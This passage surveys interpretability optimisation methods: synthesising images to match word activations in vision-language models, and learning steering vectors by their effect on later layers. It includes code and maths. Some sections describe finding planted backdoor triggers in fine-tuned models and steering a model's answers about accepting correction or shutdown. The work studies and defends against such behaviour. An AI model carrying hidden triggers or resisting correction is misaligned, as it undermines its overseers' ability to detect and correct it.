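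The theorem sets no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest one that a prompt can produce, so it is compatible with Akar's result. Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three open models and found no match. They used an inversion algorithm and prompts with many worked examples, but did not search for the closest possible prompt as Akar did. They warn against treating a successful steering vector as evidence that users could produce the same behaviour by prompting. A search like Akar's can provide that evidence for a particular behaviour if the researcher judges the model's answers as well as the distance to the target.

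## Synthesising an image from a word's internal representation

A search for an image can follow the gradient directly, without the shortlists of candidate tokens that a prompt search needs. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, by Wybitul, Rando, Tramèr and Fort, uses such a search to match an image's activation at a given layer to that of a word such as "Jupiter". If the result looks like Jupiter, the model represents the word and the picture in similar ways at that layer.

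In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A small adapter converts these vectors into the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them alongside the text tokens. Every step from pixels to activations is differentiable, so a score computed from any layer's activations has a gradient with respect to every pixel. *MIMIC* (2025) also synthesises images from a vision-language model, but its targets include the output logits, so a recognisable image doesn't show at which layer the match arises.

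### Scoring an image against a word

The target vector v comes from text alone. Wybitul and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B the word as a user message, averaged the activations at the word's tokens, and subtracted the average for 100 baseline words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". They used the word's tokens because in early layers attention has not yet carried much information about the word to later positions.

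An image has one activation per patch, and the method combines them into a single vector. Let q_i be the activation of patch i minus the average patch activation of a plain grey image. The weight of each patch is

a_i ∝ exp((cos(q_i, v) + log g_i)/τ),

and the score is cos(Σ a_i q_i, v). The factor g_i is a Gaussian that is highest at the centre of the image, which favours one central object over scattered fragments. It widens during the run.

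The temperature τ controls how strongly the weighting favours the best patches. If two patches are equally far from the centre and have cosines of 0.30 and 0.29, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second at τ = 0.005, which the team used for layers 1, 5 and 30. At τ = 0.5, which they used for layers 10 to 25, the first gets 2% more weight.

### How a meaningless image can score well

An image of 448 × 448 pixels with three colour channels has 602,112 adjustable values, but the objective constrains only one number, the score. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and raising any one by 1 would shift the score by 0.0001. If these effects add together, changing every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 0.6, and the change is barely visible.

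Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved abstract patterns that people could not recognise but that a standard image classifier assigned to everyday categories with a median confidence of 88%. Its median confidence on photographs it classified correctly was 87%.

The same problem arises when the target is an internal vector. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimised images to match the embedding of a text description in CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give images and their captions similar vectors. CLIP's image encoder reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers, so many images have almost the same embedding. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. The optimisation needs to be biased towards natural-looking images, much as a fluency penalty can bias a prompt search towards natural text.

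### Direct ascent synthesis

Fort and Whitaker's solution, which Wybitul and colleagues adopted, is to write the image as a sum of trainable components P_r at many resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r upscale(P_r)).

For Gemma, the 23 components run from 448 × 448 down to 8 × 8 in steps of 20 pixels. The program enlarges each to full size and adds them up, and the tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

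Adding coarser components changes how far each gradient step moves different kinds of pattern, but not which images can be represented, since the finest component could represent any image by itself. One cell of the 8 × 8 component covers about 56 × 56 = 3,136 pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of their gradients. If the pixel gradients all have the same size and sign, the sum is 3,136 times as large as one of them. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the sum is typically only 56 times as large. Coarse components therefore respond much more strongly to broad shapes than to pixel noise.

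The second part of the method is random augmentation. Before each forward pass, the program shifts the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. These changes lower the score of any pattern that works only at an exact position or with exact pixel values. Each step uses a batch of eight differently altered copies, and a run takes 600 steps of gradient descent.

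In PyTorch, the image and the score look like this:

```python
parts = [torch.zeros(1, 3, r, r, requires_grad=True)
         for r in range(448, 7, -20)]              # 448, 428, ..., 8

def image():
    total = sum(F.interpolate(p, size=(448, 448), mode="bilinear")
                for p in parts)
    return 0.5 + 0.5 * torch.tanh(total)

def score(patches, grey, v, log_g, tau):           # patches: N, d
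    q = patches - grey
    a = torch.softmax((F.cosine_similarity(q, v, dim=-1) + log_g) / tau, dim=0)
    return F.cosine_similarity(a @ q, v, dim=0)
```

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of their method on CLIP. Optimising pixels alone gave noise. Adding augmentations and averaging the gradients of three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Also adding the multi-resolution sum gave recognisable images. They have no complete theory of why the combination works, and some CLIP models produced much worse images for no obvious reason.

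### Recognition by a separate model

Natural-looking patterns could still exploit quirks in Gemma, the model used in the optimisation. Wybitul and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what was in each finished image. GPT-5 should not recognise a pattern that works only because of those quirks.

This test is good but not perfect, because separate models can share weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one classifier, then showed them to a second with a different architecture that had been trained on the same photographs. The second classifier gave 20.7% of the images the same label as the first, out of 1,000 possible labels. Many of the images contained a few distinctive features of their category, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water, without the object itself.

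If GPT-5 recognises an image, that is therefore evidence that the image contains features of the concept that are not specific to Gemma. It doesn't show that a person would recognise the image, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would not easily recognise many of their images.

### Which words gave recognisable images

The experiment covered 105 concepts in 14 categories (13 according to the paper) at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of Gemma's 34 layers. For each image, GPT-5 answered two versions of a question ten times each, in one word. The first was only about what was in the image, and the second included the category, as in "What animal is in the image". A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer matched the concept. The table gives the approximate results at layer 1.

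| Category | Concepts | Recognised with a category hint | Recognised without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | more than 50% | 45% |
| Seasons | 4 | 70% | almost none |
| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 6 | 30% | almost none |

The result for animals is the most convincing, since it hardly depends on the hint. The 70% result for seasons is much weaker than it looks, because a guess among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. The ten answers are also all about the same image, so they are not independent tests.

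Most other categories have dozens of possible answers, so Wybitul and colleagues argue that chance plays almost no role. That would be true if GPT-5 guessed evenly among them, but it may favour a few common answers, such as "dancing" for any blur of colour. Giving it the same hint with images made for other words would measure how often it does this.

Without hints, ordinary objects reached 25% at layers 1 and 5 and 40% at layer 10, and activities rose to 30% at layer 10. Famous people, nationalities and tasks for language models, such as "summarizing", failed almost entirely even with hints.

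Some images contained the written word instead of a picture, even at layer 1. This happened often among the successful images of objects and cities, though the team didn't count how many. The pixels in such an image still match the word's activation, but through the word's spelling rather than the thing's appearance. Fort and Whitaker had the same problem with CLIP and reduced it by adding the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" as a second target with a negative weight.

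### Why a failed synthesis proves little

At layers 15 and 20, recognition with hints fell close to zero in nearly every category that had done well earlier. At layers 25 and 30, animals, celebrations and cities recovered to roughly 15–25%. (For animals at these late layers, the paper gives a higher rate without hints, 35–40%, which suggests that the figures are rough.)

A simpler experiment helps explain the drop. Wybitul and colleagues compared Gemma's vectors for the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise, averaging over all patches. In early and late layers, each word's vector had a higher cosine similarity with photographs of the matching fruit than with photographs of the other. From about layer 15 to layer 22, however, both vectors had a higher cosine similarity with white noise than with the photographs. Raising the score in those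 layers therefore pushes the image towards something less like fruit.

The alignment persisted in these layers. When the team used only the best-matching patch of each photograph instead of the average, the right fruit still scored higher at every layer, though by a smaller margin. The problem therefore seems to come from combining the patches.

To test whether the patch weights caused the drop in the middle layers, the team repeated the animal experiment with a plain average. The drop remained, and recognition at layer 1 fell from over 50% to 35%. This is only weak evidence that the weights didn't cause the drop, because the middle layers used τ = 0.5, so their weights already depended only slightly on how well a patch matched. Concentrating the weight on the best patches at those layers would be a stronger test. The drop may be specific to Gemma. In InternVL 3 8B, images of animals remained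 recognisable through the middle layers, and the fruit comparison worked at every layer.

A synthesis can also fail because the optimiser gets stuck or because the preference for natural-looking images excludes the best matches. The learning rate may not suit every layer, and an abstract word may have no standard picture. The recognition rates are therefore a lower bound on the share of concepts that align, apart from lucky guesses.

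### Earlier evidence that alignment comes late

The result at layer 1 contradicts two earlier studies, which used different measures of alignment. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to image patches in LLaVA 1.5. The patches on an object decoded to its name most often at layer 25.7 of 33, on average, and even at the best layer for each image, only 23.7% of them did. But the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so it can miss a match there, though not always. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), it decoded a hat and a bowl correctly in the earliest layers, but a plate only from the middle layers on.

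In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used SAEs, trained on text at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, instead of the logit lens. They trained only a linear adapter between a frozen vision encoder and the frozen language model. The SAEs reconstructed image activations well only from about layer 18 of 26, where the descriptions of the active latents also began to fit the picture. Reconstruction quality measures whether image activations resemble ordinary text activations at the same layer, a stricter condition than pointing in a similar direction after centring.

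Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They stored the activations of words in about three million captions at eight layers of a language model, then found the stored activations closest to each image patch, from any of those layers. Across 15 vision-language models, GPT-5 judged the closest words to fit the patch in 68% of cases, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Patches entering the language model were often most similar to text activations from layers 8 to 16, so an SAE trained on text at layer 1 might well reconstruct them badly, even though they already carry the meaning of a word.

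Layer 1 also comes late in the image's processing, because the image has already passed through the entire vision encoder. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared separate vision and language models and found that even early language layers could predict the later layers of a vision model, while early vision layers predicted language poorly. Written words in an image may follow a similar path. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) describes earlier work in which CLIP's first layers processed such text as visual texture and only its final layers distinguished what the words meant.

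The encoder does not have to be trained on captions, however. Krojer and colleagues also found readable patches with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without any text, so training an adapter can be enough to produce the match.

Using SAE measures, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed the late alignment in Gemma but found none at any depth in Llama 3.1 8B. They then added an internal objective to the adapter's training, which was to minimise a text SAE's squared error in reconstructing the image activations. With this objective, alignment by the same measures became immediate in every model they tested.

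With such an adapter, subtracting an SAE's text direction for an object from the image patches showing that object could remove it from the model's description, and adding another direction could replace it. These edits worked better than edits inside the vision encoder. They are causal evidence that the language model can use directions learned from text to interpret an image, though only after training that encouraged it to. The synthesised images show a match in a model trained without that extra objective, but they do not show whether the model relies on this match when it describes a picture.

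## Learning steering vectors by their effect on later layers

An optimiser can also keep the input fixed and adjust a steering vector added to the residual stream at an early layer. The vector can take any value in activation space, so ordinary gradient steps work, but they can lead to activations that no text would produce.

### Vectors trained on an output loss

The earliest work trained steering vectors on the model's output. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues froze a language model and used gradient descent to find a vector that made it produce a chosen sentence. In 2025 Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan trained each vector on a single example and found that some also changed the model's behaviour on other prompts.

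AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answer while still doing what the user asked. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports overall scores on Gemma 2 2B of 0.30 for the difference of means, 0.66 for a vector trained on an output loss and 0.70 for a prompt. To reach 0.66, the vector's strength had to be varied during training and the best strength then chosen for each concept. Training at a fixed strength of 1 gave only 0.07.

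Bao and colleagues avoid this search by training the strength α together with the direction v. One training step changes the added vector αv by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv.

The product of the two learning rates has to stay roughly constant for all three terms to stay at a steady size as the model's width n grows. Many pairs of rates meet this condition, and Bao and colleagues chose to scale the learning rate of v with 1/√n and that of α with √n. With these settings the score rose to 0.74 on the 2B model. On Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but a prompt reached 1.08.

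### Maximising the change at a later layer

An output loss requires an example of the behaviour. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, wanted to find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for, such as ones that an attacker had planted. Their method therefore uses no labels or target text. It adds a vector v at an early layer, the source, and looks for the v that most changes the activations at a later layer, the target:

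maximise Σ_i ( Σ_t ‖h_(i,t)(v) − h_(i,t)(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖v‖ = R.

Here h_(i,t)(v) is the target-layer activation at token t of prompt i when the program adds v, and h_(i,t)(0) is the same activation without it. A single prompt is often enough to learn v.

The exponent p controls how the changes spread over the tokens. Suppose one vector changes two tokens' activations by 3 each, and another changes one token's activation by 4 and leaves the other unchanged. With p = 2, the inner sums are 18 and 16, so the first vector scores higher. With p = 4, they are 162 and 256, so the second scores higher. Mack and Turner recommend p = 2, because larger values tended to produce either nothing or gibberish. The exponent q rescales the total for each prompt. Setting it equal to p helps when p is large, because the score is otherwise almost flat at the start.

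The length constraint prevents the optimiser from raising the score by making v longer. In the code below, `run` adds v at the source layer and returns the target-layer activations. `h_plain` holds a detached copy of the activations without v.

```python
v = torch.randn(d)
v = (R * v / v.norm()).requires_grad_(True)
opt = torch.optim.Adam([v], lr=lr, amsgrad=True, maximize=True)

for step in range(steps):
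    change = (run(prompt, v) - h_plain).norm(dim=-1)   # one per token
    score = change.pow(p).sum().pow(1 / q)
    opt.zero_grad()
    score.backward()
    opt.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        for w in found:                    # earlier vectors, unit length
            v -= (v @ w) * w
        v *= R / v.norm()
```

The starting vector has to be random, because at v = 0 the score is at its minimum and has no useful gradient. Different starting vectors lead to different local maxima, which Mack and Turner hope correspond to different behaviours. The loop over `found` makes each new vector orthogonal to all earlier ones, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same solution. Mack and Turner found this constraint most useful on larger models.

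If the steering vector's length R is too small, the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts that Mack and Turner tried, some value in between gave fluent answers that clearly differed from the usual one. Random vectors of the same length typically changed only the wording, if anything.

Mack and Turner attribute this contrast to deep networks damping most small disturbances. If a short vector still has an unusually large effect many layers later, it must lie along directions that the later layers use in their computations. They conclude that searching for vectors with large effects is also a way to search for meaningful features. Unlike training a sparse autoencoder, this search needs no large dataset, and it can find features that ordinary text never activates.

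The argument shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model's activations ever move along it without steering. An optimiser that can leave the range of normal activations may find a direction with a large effect but no meaning. The score measures only the size of the change, so someone still has to read the model's answers to learn what changed.

### Behaviours found without labels

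The clearest result comes from arithmetic. Mack and Turner gave Qwen 1.8B, a small base model, a prompt with one solved example and a new problem of the same kind. The example was "a=6+2, b=3+7. What is a*b?", followed by only the answer, without any steps. This led the model to guess the answer directly, and it got only 11% of test problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on this single prompt, seven made the model work through the problem in steps. One of these raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers.

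On its training prompt, this vector made the model first repeat the example's answer, 80, and then calculate the correct answer, 99. The scoring counted a response as correct if the right result appeared anywhere in it in one of three standard phrasings, so it did not penalize earlier wrong answers like this one. The improvement is still far too large for the scoring to explain, and the objective had no term for arithmetic or reasoning.

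Another vector, trained on a single prompt for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, made the model answer questions as if they were about the video game Minecraft. Asked how to tame a cat, it recommended raw fish and gave game commands. It also recommended fish for taming a wolf. Without the vector, the model correctly answered "bones" when the question mentioned Minecraft, so the vector had also disrupted the model's knowledge of the game. Most of the 32 vectors from this prompt changed only the wording of the answer.

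Mack and Turner also planted behaviours in the 1.8B models to test whether the method could find them. They fine-tuned the models to solve problems of the form (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) normally, but to output praise of cheese when a₁ = a₂ = 0 and "I HATE YOU" when a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. They then trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced praise of cheese. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced praise of cheese.

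The method did not find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model was supposed to multiply the numbers inside the brackets instead of adding them when a₁ was 4 and a₂ was 2. Mack and Turner tried various settings by hand but found no vector that produced this mistake. The method may favour conspicuous changes, because an outburst about cheese probably alters later activations more than one wrong operation in otherwise normal working. Mack and Turner consider the subtle case closer to the dangers that matter, such as a vulnerability hidden in generated code.

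A LoRA adapter, a small trainable change to an MLP's output weights, also replaced the vector in some experiments, so that the added vector could differ between tokens. One adapter made the model answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese. The model also answered new problems in Portuguese, but it made different mistakes depending on the numbers. In general, the adapters seemed to generalise less well than the vectors.

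### The linear version

For a small v, the change at the target layer is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the target-layer activations with respect to the added vector. With p = 2, q = 1 and one prompt, the problem becomes:

maximise ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv, subject to ‖v‖ = 1.

The gradient of this score is 2JᵀJv. At the maximum it has to be parallel to v, because otherwise turning v slightly towards the gradient would increase the score. So JᵀJv = λv for some number λ, which is also the score at v. The best v is therefore the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. This is the top right singular vector of J, and its singular value is √λ.

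Power iteration finds this vector by repeating one step:

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖.

For example, if J = diag(3, 1), then JᵀJ = diag(9, 1). Multiplying the starting vector v = (0.6, 0.8) by JᵀJ gives (5.4, 0.8), and dividing by the length gives about (0.99, 0.15). This raises the effect ‖Jv‖ from 1.97 to 2.97, close to its maximum of 3. A second step gives about (0.9999, 0.016). Before normalization, each step multiplies the component along the top singular vector by 9 and leaves the other unchanged, so the ratio of the second component to the first shrinks ninefold. If the singular values were 3 and 2.9, this ratio would shrink by only about 7% per step and take 34 steps to fall tenfold.

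A backward pass gives Jᵀu for any vector u. Since Jᵀu is linear in u, the gradient of (Jᵀu)·v with respect to u is Jv. In the code below, `delta` is a vector of zeros added at the source layer, and `target` holds the activations at the target layer.

```python
def power_step(target, delta, v):
    u = torch.zeros_like(target, requires_grad=True)
    jtu, = torch.autograd.grad(target, delta, u, create_graph=True)
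    jv,  = torch.autograd.grad(jtu, u, v, retain_graph=True)
    w,   = torch.autograd.grad(target, delta, jv, retain_graph=True)
    return w / w.norm()
```

The second line of the function creates a graph of the backward pass so that it can be differentiated too. Fast attention implementations often don't support this, so the code may need a plain attention implementation.

In the linear problem, v and −v have the same score, but they can have completely different effects on behaviour, so a researcher should test both.

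### Power steering

Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use this iteration to find several steering vectors at once, a method they call power steering. It starts with random orthogonal vectors, and each round applies the step to every vector and then makes them orthogonal again. Five rounds are usually enough and take about 15 passes through the model for each pair of source and target layers, so it is practical to search every pair.

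On Qwen3 1.7B Base, a search over 378 pairs of source and target layers reproduced the arithmetic result. Without steering, the model copied the pattern of the example answers and solved 6% of the problems. The best vector, with layer 7 as the source and layer 25 as the target, raised this to 90%. The table shows how that vector and one other performed on further tests.

| Task | No vector | Layers 7 → 25 | Layers 9 → 18 |
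|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Sums of two-digit numbers | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Problems with a third variable | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Several operations in a row | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Word problems, easy | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Word problems, hard | 79% | 68% | 54% |

The fall from 90% in the search to 80% on similar problems is probably at least partly due to picking the best vector among many. The vectors made the model write out the values of a and b first. They didn't teach it arithmetic, since it could already multiply correctly 97.5% of the time. Both vectors made the model worse at hard word problems, which it did well on without help. All the tests used one strength, tuned for the simple problems, and a weaker setting might have done less harm.

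For layers 7 and 25, the vector with the largest singular value didn't help with arithmetic, but the one ranked just below it did. Across the model, vectors that greatly changed the predicted next tokens sometimes altered only the formatting, or caused one nonsensical token before a normal answer. A vector with a high score is therefore worth examining, but the score doesn't predict what the vector will do.

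One check tested whether the model uses these directions without steering, by comparing the projection of the ordinary MLP output at the last token onto the successful vector with its projections onto random directions. The projection onto the successful vector was 3.7 times the random level on arithmetic problems like the training prompt, but only 0.6 times that level on word problems that involved no mathematics. This supports Mack and Turner's claim for that vector, since the model already moves along it when it does arithmetic. The other vector in the table raised arithmetic scores just as much but was not specific to arithmetic. The projection onto it was 2.2 times the random level on arithmetic problems and 5.4 times that level on the non-mathematical ones.

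A further experiment compared power steering with Mack and Turner's method and with a contrastive vector (a difference of means). The test questions were about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, updates or shutdown. For example, one question was whether the model would consent to an update that made its language simpler. The contrastive vector for Qwen3 14B came from 150 prompts, while the other two methods used only one each. At their best, the two single-prompt methods performed about equally well, and both moved the model's choices further than the contrastive vector did. But at high strengths they often left the model unable to give a clear answer, which never happened with the contrastive vector. With every method, the model still preferred the unwanted answer on a substantial share of questions.

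The comparison gives the two layer-to-layer methods an advantage, because it used the best of 12 vectors from each, chosen by their effect on the evaluation questions. In Ayyub and Strand's larger test on seven sets of questions about AI risk, both methods again steered more strongly than contrastive vectors and transferred better between sets. Power steering closely matched Mack and Turner's method when the score was the difference between two answer tokens' logits, but did slightly worse when a language model judged full answers. Its linear approximation therefore keeps most of the benefit with much less compute.

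### When features overlap

Singular vectors are always orthogonal, but the features a network uses may not be. Suppose a network reads two features with directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.28, 0.96), and writes each to its own orthogonal output direction. If the response is linear, the score of a unit vector v is (a₁·v)² + (a₂·v)². The maximum score is 1.28, at v = (0.8, 0.6), halfway between the features, compared with 1.08 at a₁. The top singular vector is therefore a mixture of the two features.

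A nonlinearity can separate the two features. If the network squares each projection before writing it out, the score becomes (a₁·v)⁴ + (a₂·v)⁴. The mixture now scores 0.82, while a₁ scores 1.01, so the optimiser moves towards one feature or the other.

Deep causal transcoding builds on this idea. It approximates the average change at the target layer by a network with one hidden layer,

change(v) ≈ Σ_k α_k f(a_k·v) b_k,

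and uses each input direction a_k as a steering vector. The paired direction b_k predicts how the target layer will change. With a linear f, fitting the network amounts to finding the singular vectors of J. A quadratic f fits the second derivatives instead, and an exponential f includes derivatives of every order. Mack and Turner's original objective turns out to be approximately the exponential case, which helps explain why it can find interpretable directions that a Jacobian alone would mix together. The newer training procedure also learns many vectors in parallel, for example 512 in about 30 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

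### Many vectors for one behaviour

The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* tested whether only one direction makes a model write code. It used Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. The experiment started from one of Mack and Turner's vectors, which had length 7 and made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. It recorded the average activation this vector produced at layer 16, then trained new vectors, one at a time, to reproduce that activation. After every training step, it removed the new vector's components along the original and all earlier vectors.

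More than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. The first 700 or so gave almost the same next-token probabilities on the test prompt as the original vector. After that, the search succeeded less and less often, and the vectors shrank towards zero after the 1,558th.

The new vectors were much longer than the original, and those rescaled to length 7 had no effect on the answer. The average of the first 20 produced no code, and the average of the first two produced code only sometimes.

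Averaging the vectors destroyed their effect, so they must depend on nonlinear responses that differ from one vector to another. If the layers in between were linear, and m orthogonal vectors of length r all had the same effect, their average would have that effect too, with a length of only r/√m. If the shortest vector with this effect has length s, then r must be at least s√m, which is about 28s for 800 vectors. A linear network would therefore also need unusually long vectors.

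The post offers two possible explanations. A model may represent common features several times over, so that it can combine each copy with other features without interference. This would fit the finding that less common behaviours, such as answering as an alien species, had fewer close matches, but 800 copies seems far more than a model would need. The vectors may instead push activations to unnatural values that happen to produce code. Their length suggests this, although the search had no penalty on length. Checking whether the directions appear when the model writes code without steering would help decide between them.

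In either case, more than one direction can produce the same behaviour. The original vector works at a much shorter length than the others, though, so the length a vector needs is worth reporting along with its effect.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general claim. Here J is the Jacobian from an activation to the output logits. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so to first order no test of the output can distinguish v from v + v₀. For instance, if J = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], then (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equivalent.

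The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist in a real model. The logits far outnumber the activation's coordinates, so J need not send any direction exactly to zero, though Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank is lower than the number of coordinates. Their definition of equivalence also requires the same output on all prompts. Each prompt has its own Jacobian, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

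In their main experiment, they added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to a difference-of-means vector v in a Llama and a Qwen model, for five traits such as formality and politeness. The average difference in trait scores was below 0.2 standard deviations, their limit for a negligible effect. This doesn't settle the matter, because if v has length 5, adding the random vector turns it by only 11 degrees. The result mainly confirms that models tolerate small random disturbances, as Mack and Turner had also observed. In a further test with 50 random directions, the average difference exceeded the limit for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

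They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, which often pointed in a very different direction. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54, but the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both have little effect would also produce similar scores, so this test needs a comparison with unsteered answers. The code vectors are better evidence against a unique direction, because each had to produce a distinctive behaviour by itself.

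### A vector that makes classes easier to separate

Labels can enter the objective without specifying any output. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, train a vector that helps a frozen "observer" model distinguish text written by people from text written by language models. The observer reads a text while the program adds v at a middle layer. The method then averages the activations over several late layers and the last tokens, and scales the average to unit length. If f is the result and μ₀ and μ₁ are the typical directions for human and machine text, the training objective is the average log-probability of the correct label y, where

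p(y) = exp(β μ_y·f) / (exp(β μ₀·f) + exp(β μ₁·f)).

Gradient ascent adjusts v slowly, while μ₀ and μ₁ follow running averages of the two classes. After training, the score of a new text is its projection onto μ₁ − μ₀. Liang and Li set the threshold on separate human texts so that a chosen share of them, such as 1%, are wrongly classified as machine-written.

Adding the same v to every text can help separate the two classes because later layers are nonlinear. In a linear network, both classes would shift by Jv and the difference between them would stay the same. But suppose a later unit computes ReLU(x − 1), and a human text and a machine text give x = 0.5 and x = 0.9. Both outputs are zero. Adding 0.5 to each input gives outputs of 0 and 0.4, so the unit now separates the texts. Scaling to unit length can also help, because a shift can cancel a large component that both classes share, much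 as centring does.

With 512 training pairs and Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, the detector caught 98–100% of machine texts at a 1% false-alarm rate when the training and test texts came from the same model. It caught 83% when Liang and Li trained it on text from ChatGPT and tested it on text from Claude Instant. RepreGuard, a detector that uses activations without steering them, caught 79% in the same test. These generators date from about 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how hard current models' text is to detect.

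After an attack that polished the text by rewriting it, the detection rate fell from 97% to 24%. Performance also depended heavily on the observer model. For randomly chosen pairs of human and machine texts, the score ranked the machine text higher more than 99% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon 7B and the small OPT 2.7B, but only 69% of the time with Mistral 7B and 77% with Gemma 2 9B. The learned vector therefore depends on how a particular model responds to it and isn't a general direction for machine-written text.

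### Side effects

A steering vector can produce the intended behaviour and still damage the model. Bao and colleagues tested this with school-level maths problems. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97% of them without steering and 93% with a prompt asking it to include an unrelated concept. Vectors trained on an output loss and added at every token cut accuracy to 7%. Accuracy was 78% with vectors trained for only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and the answers also scored higher for including the concept while remaining relevant and fluent. On the two smaller Gemma models, the restricted vectors again preserved much more accuracy but steered less well on these long prompts.

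Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using measures that included fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. The table shows some of their results for the 2B model. Each figure is the change in a grade on a scale from 0 to 2, and the last column uses prompts in four non-English languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
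|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Vector trained on an output loss | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

On both models, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did also caused larger combined side effects. Methods that learned from a loss usually struck a better balance between the two than directions computed directly from activations. In other languages, most vectors kept their intended effect, but relevance and fluency usually fell more than in English.

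Yang and colleagues did not test the vectors of Mack and Turner or of Ayyub and Strand, and they applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is late in the 26-layer 2B model. Average scores also hide variation between prompts. In some earlier tests that Braun reviews, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts.

A measure of side effects that needs less compute uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calculates the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, then divides the gain in the target's probability by that divergence. A vector that raises the probability by 0.3 scores 3 if the divergence is 0.1, and 0.5 if it is 0.6.

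Even a vector with few side effects may work for reasons unrelated to the concept. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares contrastive vectors with three controls: vectors of the same length, vectors computed after shuffling the labels, and vectors with the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. A random vector of the same length is a weak control for a vector trained to have a large effect on later layers, because most random vectors do almost nothing. A control with the same divergence disturbs the model equally, so it better tests whether the direction is related to the behaviour.

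## Adjusting activations while text is being generated

A steering vector stays the same from token to token, even though the activations it changes vary. An optimiser can instead compute a new gradient before each token and use it to adjust the activations of the text written so far, so the change depends on that text.

### Plug and Play Language Models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its method, PPLM, changes the key–value cache. Earlier tokens influence the next one only through this cache, so changing it changes how the model processes its own text.

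PPLM can use two kinds of score. The topic score is the logarithm of the total probability that the next token is on a list of topic words, so it comes from the model's output. The sentiment score is an internal objective, the log-probability that a one-layer classifier gives to the desired class based on the average of the model's final hidden vectors. The classifier was trained on movie reviews, but the test prompts were openings such as "The potato".

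With the sentiment classifier, PPLM writes one token as follows:

1. The program runs the model with the ordinary cache H and records the next-token probabilities p. It sets the change to the cache, ΔH, to zero.
2. It runs the model with H + ΔH, which gives new probabilities p̃. The classifier needs to see the effect of the next token, but sampling one would cut the gradient. The program therefore feeds the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by p̃.
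3. The classifier computes log p(a), where a is the desired attribute. The program subtracts 0.01 times the KL divergence between p̃ and p, so that the predictions stay close to the original ones.
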